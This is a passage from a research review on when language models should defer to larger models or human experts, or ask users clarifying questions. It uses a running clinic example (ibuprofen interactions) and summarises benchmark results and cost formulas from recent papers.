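Here $s$ is the problem and the text so far, and $H$ is the number of continuation tokens (64 in FutureBridge). If the small model gives the continuation an average log-probability of −0.5 after one candidate and −0.8 after another, the first candidate scores higher. A small add-on network learns to predict these scores from only the text so far and the candidate, so FutureBridge doesn't need the continuation at inference.

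FutureBridge also takes eight candidates from each model, which leaves about 13 after removing duplicates. It calls the large model only when the small model's entropy is unusually high, and at most eight times per problem. This decision depends only on the small model, so the large model doesn't have to run at every token.

Average accuracy over five maths tests rose from 37.3% to 50.4% with a small model of 1.7 billion parameters and a large one of 32 billion. The next table shows the effects of the candidates and the ranking separately.

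| Candidates | Ranking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' | FutureBridge's score | 50.4% |
| Both models' | Large model's probability | 47.2% |
| Small model's only | FutureBridge's score | 47.9% |
| Small model's only | Large model's probability | 49.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the system should choose tokens by whether the small model can use them. The first two rows support this, but the last two are evidence against it. Among the small model's own candidates, choosing by the large model's probability worked better, and this also held on each of the three largest tests. One explanation is that the small model can usually continue from a token it proposed itself, so the extra score matters mainly for tokens it wouldn't have considered. There is good evidence for the complete FutureBridge system, but the evidence for the general claim is mixed.

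The system called the large model an average of 4.8 times per problem, for one token each time, and took 3.3 times as long as the small model alone. Ranking the small model's candidates by the large model's probability took 3.2 times as long as the small model alone, so each call added about 45% of the time that the small model needs for a whole solution. Memory use rose from 8.6 to 78.1 gigabytes because the large model has to stay loaded between calls. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy or time for the large model alone, so it isn't clear how much either method saves compared with using the large model for everything.

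### Agents that defer single steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions and reading the results. The clinic's agent might look up a patient's record, check for drug interactions, and cancel a prescription. One wrong action can spoil the rest of the task, and some actions are hard to undo, so it makes sense for the agent to get help before taking a doubtful one.

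In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a cheaper model writes out its reasoning at each step and then proposes an action. If its uncertainty in the words of the action exceeds a threshold, it defers the step to an expensive model, which reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

Uncertainty in the action predicted mistakes better than uncertainty in the reasoning. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge 2,411 steps from 100 household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld, and it marked 856 as mistakes. The average entropy of the action's tokens separated these mistakes from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the entropy of the reasoning. Reasoning can take many acceptable forms, so its token probabilities vary for reasons unrelated to mistakes.

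They set the threshold by running the cheaper model alone and finding the value that would have triggered a chosen number of calls to the expensive model per task. With deferral on, the expensive model's actions lead to situations the cheaper model wouldn't have reached, so the actual number of calls differs somewhat from the target.

Qwen3-80B, the small model here, completed 68.3% of 400 ALFWorld tasks alone, and GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%. Deferring some steps from Qwen3-80B to GPT-5.2 raised success to as much as 80.8%. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that deferring about 15% of decisions was enough to match GPT-5.2. But deferring steps at random, at the same target rate, already brought success to about 77%. On MiniGrid, where the agent navigates a grid of cells, the small model had a success rate of 85.5% alone, 93.0% with random deferral and 95.0% with the best uncertainty scores.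 Most of the gain therefore comes from occasional help from a second model, perhaps because it breaks the loops in which the small model keeps returning to the same room. The uncertainty score's own contribution is less certain, because the standard deviations are one to three points.

Deferring a step also spreads the overhead of switching models over more work than deferring a token does. The large model still has to read the task so far, but it then writes a piece of reasoning and an action instead of a single token. Suppose a step takes 1 unit of compute with the small model and 20 with the large one, including reading. Deferring 15% of steps then takes an average of 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4 units per step. The small model's reasoning on the deferred steps is wasted, but it accounts for only 0.15 of the 4 units.

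## When should a model ask the user a question instead of answering?

A larger model can't supply information the user left out. In the ibuprofen question, the patient didn't say which tablets they take, so the assistant has to ask, whether it uses the small model or the large one. But asking only helps when it's unclear what the user means or wants. If the patient names the tablets and the assistant still can't tell whether they interact with ibuprofen, it should defer or decline to answer.

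A threshold on ordinary confidence doesn't separate these two kinds of doubt. Suppose the patient is equally likely to take ramipril or amlodipine. One model gives "no" a probability of 1 for ramipril and 0 for amlodipine, while another gives it 0.5 for either drug. When the question doesn't name the drug, both models give "no" a probability of 0.5, so a threshold treats them the same. Asking which tablets the patient takes would raise the first model's confidence to 1 but leave the second's at 0.5.

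*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) separates ambiguity in the query from the model's lack of knowledge by adding different clarifications to the query and comparing the model's answers. If the answers differ between the clarified versions, the query is ambiguous. Any uncertainty that remains within one version comes from a lack of knowledge. Researchers often call these two kinds of uncertainty aleatoric and epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) objects to calling ambiguity aleatoric, because the term means irreducible and asking the user a question can reduce ambiguity.

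According to *Clarify When Necessary* (2023), a system should look for highly ambiguous queries that the model has the knowledge to answer once the user has explained. The paper tests uncertainty scores under a budget by clarifying only the queries that a score ranks highest and measuring how well the system then performs.

### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard formula from decision theory. Let $b$ be the model's beliefs about what the user wants, and $V(b)$ the expected value of the best action under those beliefs. If the user gives reply $y$ to question $q$, the beliefs become $b_y$. The value of asking is

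$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b),$$

and the model should ask if this exceeds the cost of the question to the user.

Suppose a query has two readings with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the model knows the right answer to each. It succeeds 70% of the time if it guesses the likelier reading, and always succeeds if it asks and gets a clear reply. Asking is worthwhile if this gain of 30 percentage points outweighs the burden on the user. If the model gets only 60% of answers right under either reading, asking raises its success rate from 42% to 60%, a gain of only 18 points. A model that is also 42% confident, but about a query with a single reading, gains nothing by asking.

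The value of a question also depends on the stakes. If two readings of a request have probabilities of 90% and 10%, asking is worth 0.1 when a right answer is worth 1, and 1 when a right answer is worth 10. With a penalty of 0.5 per question, the model should guess in the first case and ask in the second. Dong and colleagues used a payoff of 1 for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease.

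An informative question is not worth asking if the answer would not change the model's response. For example, a model could learn which drug a user takes by asking "Do you take ramipril or perindopril?", but the answer would not help if the advice is the same for both. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares two versions of a system. One asks only when the value of asking, after accounting for its drawbacks, exceeds the value of acting now. The other seeks as much information as possible, so it could ask about the drugs even when the answer would not affect the advice.

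The model can also answer both readings. "If you take ramipril, avoid it; if you take amlodipine, a short course is usually fine" saves the patient a reply but takes longer to read. Suppose the penalty is 0.15 for asking a question and 0.05 for each reading answered beyond the first. Answering both of two readings is then the best choice, with a penalty of 0.05, but answering six would bring a penalty of 0.25, so the model should ask. In some tasks the model can't cover both readings, such as when an agent must either cancel a prescription or keep it.

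Dong and colleagues estimate the value of a question by having a language model state its beliefs, generate the possible replies and revise its beliefs for each one. They tested this method on guessing games, diagnosis, flights and shopping, with several different penalties per question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, and the baselines included confidence thresholds. They call the method parameter-free because nobody tunes a threshold, but the designer still has to supply the penalty for a question and the value of each outcome.

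### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Developers usually train models on the preferences of raters who see a conversation and rank several possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so rarely ask. Suppose ten people send the same ambiguous query, seven with one meaning and three with another. The seven probably prefer a complete, correct answer to a question that doesn't yet give them any information, so a majority vote trains the model to guess the more common meaning instead of asking.

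In the proposed alternative, double-turn preferences, each person replies to the clarifying question and sees the answer that follows before giving a rating. The question now leads to ten right answers and the guess to seven, so the question is preferred. If they tie, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

Zhang, Knox and Choi used simulated users to score clarifying questions. They took short factual questions for which human annotators had recorded several acceptable answers, and created one simulated user for each answer. A language model saw the query, the clarifying question and the answer that user expected, and wrote the user's reply. The system then answered, and the clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. Training made the system more likely to produce high-scoring responses than low-scoring ones.

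The table gives F1 scores for three base models on 1,960 test questions. F1 is high only if a system finds most of the expected answers and adds few wrong ones.

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
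| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn preferences beat single-turn ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The system that chooses whether to ask or answer is less impressive. It asked on 56% to 61% of queries and scored 24.3 with Llama 2. Using the best always-ask system on a random 56% of queries and answering the rest directly would score roughly 28, so the choosing system's questions must have been worse than those of the system that only had to ask.

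In judging whether the model chose correctly between asking and answering, Zhang, Knox and Choi counted a direct answer as the right choice only if the query had one reading and the model's answer would have been correct. The Llama 2 system chose correctly 61.9% of the time by this test, compared with 55.4% for a system that answered equally often but at random. Against human labels of which queries were ambiguous, it scored 53.7%, slightly above the 52.1% for random choice. A separate classifier trained to decide when to ask did better than the Llama 2 system on those labels (59.0%) but worse on the stricter test (57.7%).

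So the system learned something about when a question improves its answer, but almost nothing about ambiguity. The simulated users may explain this. Asking should not help much on queries with only one reading, but with Llama 2 it raised F1 on these from 25.4 to 38.3, a larger gain than on the ambiguous ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as evidence that clarifying questions help models recover answers in general. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user has access to the answer and gives hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it. Real users who ask a factual question usually can't give such hints, because they don't know the answer.

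Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for when a model asks and how it asks. The reward for how it asks is the amount by which the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer under a fixed model. A reply that raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9 gives a reward of 1.10, and a reply to a vague question that leaves it at 0.3 gives none. The reward for when it asks is a bonus or penalty, depending on whether a label marks the query as ambiguous. This label prevents the model from getting the full reward by asking every user a question, but a hint about the answer would still raise the reward for how it asks.

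### Rewards for the whole conversation

A single question is often not enough, particularly when the user wants a document or a program. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply by the conversations it is likely to lead to. They continue the conversation several times with a simulated user and average the reward

$$R=S-\min(\lambda T,1)+J,$$

where $S$ measures success at the task, $T$ counts the tokens the user reads and writes, $\lambda$ sets the price per token, and $J$ is a judge model's score for engagement, from 0 to 1.

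In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply assumes that the user wants common words removed, and another asks first. Both get zero for the task if they are scored immediately, since the program is wrong and the question contains no program, but the question scores much higher if they are scored two turns later. Because the token penalty is capped at 1, a conversation that has reached the cap can get longer without any further penalty.

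CollabLLM, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way, scored 16.5% on difficult maths problems discussed over several turns. The original model scored 11.0%, or 12.5% when prompted to ask questions. In a study where 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, CollabLLM users took 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted model. Some users found the prompted model repetitive. But participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show whether people would choose to answer the questions.

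Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. It asked a clarifying question in response to 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model and 15.4% for GPT-4o. It also asked needlessly in response to 27.7% of the clear ones, compared with 9.6% for the untrained model. At these rates, training adds more useful questions than needless ones only if more than about a third of queries are ambiguous. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 queries are ambiguous, it adds about 37 useful questions and 163 needless ones.

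### How often agents ask

Agents may also discover only partway through a task that a detail is missing. *Learning to Ask* (2024), which predates the current models, tested agents that had to use tools under unclear instructions. Prompting them to ask when needed improved their results significantly, but the results were still far from perfect.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In a database task, for example, the agent might be asked for "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. The agent has a tool for asking a person, who is simulated by a language model. The model supplies the missing detail if the question targets it and otherwise returns a fixed message that the question is irrelevant.

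The table shows how many of the gaps each agent asked about and how many of its questions targeted a gap.

| Model | Gaps found, database | Relevant questions, database | Gaps found, programming | Relevant questions, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

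The agents therefore missed many gaps and also asked many useless questions. With every detail supplied, they solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. On programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. (The paper's text gives slightly different best results, 38% and 12%.)

These sharp drops overstate how poorly the agents ask questions, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. An agent that independently finds each gap 61% of the time would find all of an average task's 3.8 gaps in about 16% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find them all at least once about 40% of the time, which is almost exactly Claude's result on the database tasks.

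Claude found 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database but only 11% when it saw just the task description, so asking every question at the start would not work. Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee that a model will ask about it. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, its written reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway.

Models can be selective about involving a person when the benefit is plain. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person shared a maze in which either could reach the target. GPT 5.6 Sol gave the person the first move in 82.5% of games when the person's route was shorter, and never when it wasn't. Command R, a much weaker model, showed no such pattern. The study tested moves in a game rather than answers to questions, and its four participants were also the paper's authors, but the results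 suggest that agents in HiL-Bench fail largely because they don't notice what is missing.

Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 for each relevant question, −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps found. The model found more gaps, asked fewer useless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. The test sets had only 30 tasks each. The reward also gives little weight to a person's time. Under the per-question terms alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Including the final reward lowers that threshold to about 15%.

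### When the simulated user is too helpful

The simulated person in HiL-Bench always knows the missing detail and supplies it in full. Real patients forget the names of their tablets, misread questions or stop replying. In the example where the two readings have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a question is worth 0.3 if the reply always identifies the right reading. If the reply points to the wrong one 10% of the time, the value falls to 0.2. If it does so 30% of the time, the value is zero, because trusting the reply is then no more accurate than always guessing the more common reading.

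Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how unrealistic simulated users affect training. They trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the user simulator. One simulator was an ordinary language model prompted to play a user, which is the common method. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

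The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested against that simulator. But when 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks, they preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model as the simulator helped significantly only when it was fine-tuned.

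CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing simulator, and people did prefer it, so such training doesn't always fail. Its model was larger than the one Suh and colleagues trained, and its reward included success at a known task. Suh and colleagues rewarded the general quality of replies rather than questions in particular. Their result is still a good reason to distrust gains that appear only with the simulator used in training.

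### The price of a question

Nearly all of this work includes a penalty for each question, and researchers mostly choose its size for convenience. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) initially sets the penalty for one question equal to the benefit of getting one more of the user's preferences right. If the model would guess a preference correctly 80% of the time, asking about it gains 0.2 on average but incurs a penalty of 1. Asking is then worthwhile only if the reply also prevents, on average, more than 0.8 wrong guesses about other preferences. With a penalty of 0.1, the question would be worthwhile even if it revealed nothing about other preferences. The paper also tests other penalties, but the best policy depends on which one is right.

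*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides the penalty for asking a question into the interruption, the time needed to answer and the delay to the task. Suppose a question is worth 0.3, and we subtract 0.02 for the notification, 0.05 for the time spent answering and 0.01 for each minute of waiting. The question is worth asking only if the user replies within 23 minutes. The penalty for an interruption also depends on its timing, according to earlier experiments on people at work cited in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026).

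*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to measure the burden that questions place on users. Each question has a cost of 1 unit, and a judge model adds up to 1 if the question is hard to read and up to 1 if it is avoidable, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. The table gives average reward and cost, each on a scale from 0 to 100, for eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on customer-service tasks with simulated customers.

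| Rule for asking | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Prompt to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| Ask if the estimated information gain is high enough | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Same limit, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 |

The limit cuts the demand on the customer's attention by more than half but lowers reward by 4.7 points. It is the better choice for a customer who would give up more than about 0.3 points of reward to avoid one point of attention demand. The review, which checks each question against a record of what the customer has already said, is worthwhile when that figure is above about 0.47. The information-gain rule, adapted from Dong and colleagues' method, did worse on both measures than having no limit. That may be because it scores how much the agent would learn rather than how much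 the reply would improve the result.

GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention by asking questions as any other model tested. How often a model asked didn't predict how much it gained.

When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgement of which took more effort matched the effort measure 75% of the time, excluding ties. This supports the ranking of questions by effort, but it doesn't show how much success a customer would trade for less effort. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues don't set a value for that trade-off and instead report the break-even point.

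A clinic that can't quantify the tradeoff between asking and answering could instead limit the share of helpful questions that its assistant fails to ask. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* that the assistant can meet such a limit with the fewest requests for help by asking when the probability that help would materially improve the output is above a threshold. If a question would have improved 200 of 1,000 answers and the limit is 10%, the assistant may fail to ask in 20 of those 200 cases. The assistant only learns whether a question would have helped by asking it, so their algorithm also asks at random on a small share of the queries below the threshold. At a rate of 5%, one in twenty patients whose message seems clear would still get a question.

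## What changes when the query goes to a person?

A deferral loss represents a person, such as a nurse, as it would another model, with an error rate and a penalty for each query. But people's mistakes follow different patterns from a model's, their time is limited, and they differ from one another. They may also answer differently because a model passed them the case.

### Mistakes with a pattern

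Two people with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how useful they are to a system. Suppose the clinic's assistant labels drug combinations "safe" or "unsafe", and two nurses can check the labels. Nurse A recognises 95% of safe combinations but only 70% of unsafe ones, and for nurse B these figures are reversed. If half of all combinations are safe, each nurse is right 82.5% of the time.

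Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *PLACO*, use Bayes' rule to combine a person's label $t$ with the model's probabilities:

$$P(y=j\mid t,m)=\frac{m_j\,\phi_{tj}}{\sum_k m_k\,\phi_{tk}}$$

Here $m_j$ is the model's probability for label $j$, and $\phi_{tj}$ is the chance that this person gives label $t$ when the correct label is $j$. Together, these chances form the person's confusion matrix.

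Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.8. If nurse A answers "safe", that label gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and "unsafe" gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. "Unsafe" still has the higher weight, so asking nurse A cannot change the result. If nurse B answers "safe", that label gets 0.14 and "unsafe" gets 0.04, so the result changes to "safe". Asking nurse B raises the expected accuracy from 80% to 90%, while deferring outright to nurse A would lower it to 75%.

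The formula assumes that, for a given correct label, the person's mistakes are independent of the model's. This assumption fails if an ambiguous message misleads both. The formula also requires a fixed list of labels, so a clinic could keep a confusion matrix for verdicts on drug combinations but not for letters to patients.

PLACO chooses whom to consult before anyone has answered. It predicts each person's label from the model's probabilities and that person's confusion matrix, uses these predictions to choose a group that offers good value for its cost, and collects real labels only from that group. On two human-annotated image datasets, Mallela and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than that of earlier methods at a much lower cost. They also cite earlier work in which adding people sometimes lowered accuracy.

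### When reviews form a queue

A nurse who can review 50 questions a day may have none waiting at nine o'clock and ten waiting at noon. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models this backlog as a queue. At most one query arrives in each round, and the system either returns the language model's answer or adds the query to the queue. A wrong answer costs $c_e$, a review costs $c_{\text{exp}}$, and each waiting query costs $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round.

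If the reviewer finishes one query in a round with probability $\mu$, and nothing else arrives, the expected cost of clearing a queue of $b$ queries is

$$D(b)=\frac{c_{\text{hold}}\,b(b+1)}{2\mu}.$$

With a holding cost of 1 and a service rate of 0.5, the clearing cost is $b(b+1)$. Adding a query to an empty queue raises the clearing cost by 2, because a review takes two rounds on average. Adding one behind three others raises it from 12 to 20, an increase of 8, because the new query waits for four reviews, including its own.

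The threshold therefore has to move with the backlog. Suppose a wrong answer costs 20 and the review itself costs 2. Counting only the clearing cost, deferring costs 4 when the queue is empty, so the system should defer answers with less than an 80% chance of being right. With three queries waiting, deferring costs 10 and the threshold falls to 50%. The exact rule also looks ahead to later arrivals. If $h$ is the chance that the model's answer is right, the system should defer when

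$$c_e(1-h)>c_{\text{exp}}+\Delta_t(b),$$

where $\Delta_t(b)$ is the expected increase in all later costs from adding one query to a queue of length $b$ at time $t$. This is Chow's rule with a congestion charge.

In one simulation, Saketos and colleagues varied only the reviewer's speed. When the reviewer finished a query in 20% of rounds, the average threshold was 0.27 and the system answered 77.1% of queries correctly. When the reviewer finished every query at once, the threshold was 0.875, the value Chow's rule gives without a queue, and accuracy was 99.4%.

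### Labels that arrive only after deferral

To use this rule, the system must know how often the model is right at each level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues have the system learn this during use, without a labelled dataset. But only deferred queries get labels, and only after they are reviewed. Statisticians call these selective labels. The same problem arises when the system asks the user a question.

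Selective labels make it hard to correct an overestimate of the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 60% of answers at some confidence level, and the system defers when estimated accuracy is below 75%. There is a 13% chance that the first four reviewed answers are all correct. A greedy learner, which uses the average of the labels so far, then estimates an accuracy of 100% and stops deferring at that level. It gets no more labels there, so the estimate never changes. If the estimate starts too low, the system keeps deferring and collects the labels needed to correct it.

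Saketos and colleagues therefore use the lowest accuracy that the labels leave plausible. After $N$ reviews with an observed accuracy of $\hat h$, this is the smallest $q$ for which

$$N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h,q)\le \log T+\log\log T,$$

where $T$ is the total number of rounds and $\mathrm{kl}$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. With 100,000 rounds, four right answers out of four give a lower bound of only 3%. The bound reaches 75% after 49 right answers in a row.

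This caution leads to some unnecessary reviews. Saketos and colleagues measure the effect as regret, the extra cost compared with a system that knows the true accuracies from the start. They prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$ if the accuracy at every confidence level is clearly above or below the thresholds. In the worst case it grows roughly with the square root of $T$, and no algorithm can do much better.

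The experiments tested the method on school maths (GSM8K), harder maths problems (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). The confidence score was the agreement among 20 answers to each question. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for a round of waiting. The reviewer finished a query in 35% of rounds, and the queue held at most eight queries. The table shows regret after 100,000 queries with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

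| Rule | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious learner | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Greedy learner | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| No learning, confidence taken as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Less cautious version, ignoring the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

Since a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a regret of 2,579 equals about 2.6 extra mistakes per 100 queries. Ignoring the queue did little harm on GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time and rarely needed a reviewer. On the other two datasets, ignoring the queue was the worst rule in the table.

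Learning isn't always worth the reviews it uses over this period. On NuminaMath, treating the confidence score as the model's accuracy beat the cautious learner, because the score was informative and the learner used reviews to check it. On MedMCQA, the score was almost useless, because accuracy barely changed with agreement until all 20 answers agreed, and even then only 79% were right. A clinic rarely knows in advance how informative its score will be.

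The greedy learner's results depended heavily on luck. With a smaller model on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs, with the highest regret in the runs that deferred least.

These tests used the datasets' reference answers in place of human experts, and Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. If a real nurse makes mistakes, the labels contain them, and the system learns how often the model agrees with the nurse instead of how often the model is right. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the average review time is the same for every question, although they note that the questions a model is least sure about may be harder for people too.

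### A different nurse on each shift

A deferral rule that suits one nurse may not suit her replacement. L2D-Pop (2024) gives the rule a few of the current expert's past decisions. A network turns these into an embedding of the expert, and the score for deferring depends on both the query and this embedding. The rule can then defer a question about a child's dose to a paediatric nurse but not to her colleague.

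Training such a rule normally requires many labels from many experts. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) fill in most of those labels automatically. They train one network, using a small set of labels from a given expert, to predict whether that expert would label a given image correctly. If the network predicts that the expert would, they record the correct label as the expert's answer. Otherwise, they record a random wrong one. They then train L2D-Pop on the completed records. For a new expert, the system needs only 50 of that person's past decisions and no retraining.

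With 100 real labels per expert on CIFAR-10, the classifier alone was right on 76.3% of images and the experts alone on 82.0%. A single rule for all experts raised the whole system's accuracy to 85.8%, and the rules that adapted to each expert raised it to about 89%. On images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, the single rule reached 90.2% and the best adaptive rules 92.9%.

These ten experts were simulated. Each always labeled eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes correctly and the other two incorrectly, so a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent mistakes in the small starting set can badly damage the result. A real nurse may make such mistakes, answering a question correctly in the morning and misreading a similar one at the end of a shift.

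A more basic problem is that deferring to weak experts can give worse results than never deferring. When each simulated expert knew five classes, the adaptive rules beat the classifier alone by more than 4 points, but the single rule fell 3.8 points below it. When each expert knew only two classes, the single rule was 11.8 points worse than the classifier, and the adaptive rules were 0.9 to 3.6 points worse.

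### What the person sees

Deferral rules are usually learned from records of how people answer on their own. But a nurse who receives a deferred question may see that the model passed it on, what the model would have answered, and how confident it was. Any of these could change her answer. Mallela and colleagues cite *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that how people and models interact matters in human-AI teams.

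Showing the nurse the model's answer is risky because the system defers the cases where that answer is least reliable. Suppose the nurse alone is right on 85% of deferred questions and the model on 50%. If the message leads her to copy the model's answer on a random fifth of them, her accuracy falls to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%. A deferral rule trained on her unaided answers would not account for this loss. But knowing that the model was unsure might make her check more carefully.

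### Asking an expert for information

Handing over the whole question also wastes whatever the model knows. Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative learning to ask. The expert supplies some information $h$, and a second, enriched model $g(x,h)$ uses it to answer the query $x$. The information can be a test result, a written report, the expert's own answer or her degree of certainty. If $f$ is the ordinary model and $s(x)$ is 1 when the system asks, the loss is

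$$\mathbb{1}_{f(x)\neq y}\,\mathbb{1}_{s(x)=0}+\mathbb{1}_{g(x,h)\neq y}\,\mathbb{1}_{s(x)=1}.$$

Plain deferral is the special case in which $h$ is the expert's answer and $g$ simply repeats it.

The two approaches can send different questions to the same nurse. The table gives the chance of a wrong answer on two questions. Here, asking the nurse means asking only which tablets the patient takes.

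| | Model alone | Nurse answers | Model answers with the nurse's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with unnamed tablets | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| A rash described in five words | 50% | 10% | 40% |

If the nurse has time for only one question, plain deferral should send her the one about the rash, which lowers the chance of error by 40 points, compared with 10 for the ibuprofen question. Learning to ask should send her the ibuprofen question, because her information lowers the chance of error by 35 points there, compared with 10 for the rash. The rule that Pugnana and colleagues prove optimal for a limited number of deferrals is also optimal here, with the enriched model in place of the expert.

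They propose two ways to train such a system. One trains the enriched model first and then treats it as the expert in an ordinary deferral loss, so the existing consistency results still apply. The other trains the two models and the rule jointly, using a new surrogate loss. Both need past cases in which an expert supplied the information, and few clinics are likely to have recorded it systematically. The budget also counts requests rather than the human minutes that go into team utility, so naming a tablet counts as much as writing a report.

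Pugnana and colleagues report that, on both synthetic and real expert data, learning to ask outperforms deferral when experts give richer feedback than a label. Their tasks are classification, so the results don't show how well a language model would use a nurse's note when writing a letter.

### Telling people what they lack

Instead of an answer, the model can also give the person facts that an existing recommendation leaves out. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to do this. The model reads a text and the recommendation, then lists findings from the text. The value of these findings, like that of a question to the user, is the amount by which they raise the expected payoff of the best decision above what the recommendation alone allows.

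Suppose a program has a patient's list of tablets and estimates a 70% chance that ibuprofen is safe. The patient's notes include ramipril and kidney disease. Ramipril is already on the list, so mentioning it adds nothing. If the kidney disease lowers the chance to 30%, it changes the best decision and is worth pointing out.

To estimate these values, Guo and colleagues use a language model to list the findings in the training texts. They then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the findings and the recommendation. They train the model first on the smallest set of findings that most improves each decision, then with reinforcement learning. It gets a reward of 1 for correctly listing nothing, and no reward for a finding that the text doesn't contain. The method discards rare findings because it can't estimate their value reliably. Guo and colleagues warn that some of these may matter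 to experts, as a rare allergy would in the clinic.

In a test of this result, 232 people recruited online each judged whether 28 conversations with language models were toxic. Participants always saw the conversation and a recommendation, which came from one demographic group within a large group of annotators. The majority vote of the whole group counted as the correct answer.

| Additional help | Accuracy |
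|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings that predict toxicity, chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| A trained model's direct prediction | 48.2% |
| ComplLLM's findings | 60.9% |

Only ComplLLM's findings helped participants score better than they would by guessing on a yes-or-no question. The direct prediction didn't help, even though it came from a model with at least as much useful information, possibly because participants didn't believe a verdict without reasons. This is good evidence that the form of the help matters, although scoring against the majority vote measures agreement with other people's judgement rather than with an established fact.

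ComplLLM's findings are already in the text, so it helps by drawing attention to them, and an ideal reader would gain nothing from it. Guo and colleagues also interviewed a cardiologist and an internist about six patients with suspected heart problems. Both thought most of the findings made sense, but the cardiologist noticed that ComplLLM had missed one patient's history of heart trouble.

### Agreeing and complementing

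People may ignore good advice from a model that often contradicts them. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) formalises this behaviour. The person always makes the final decision. They use their own answer when confident, and when unsure they follow the model with probability $r$, the share of their confident cases on which the model agreed with them.

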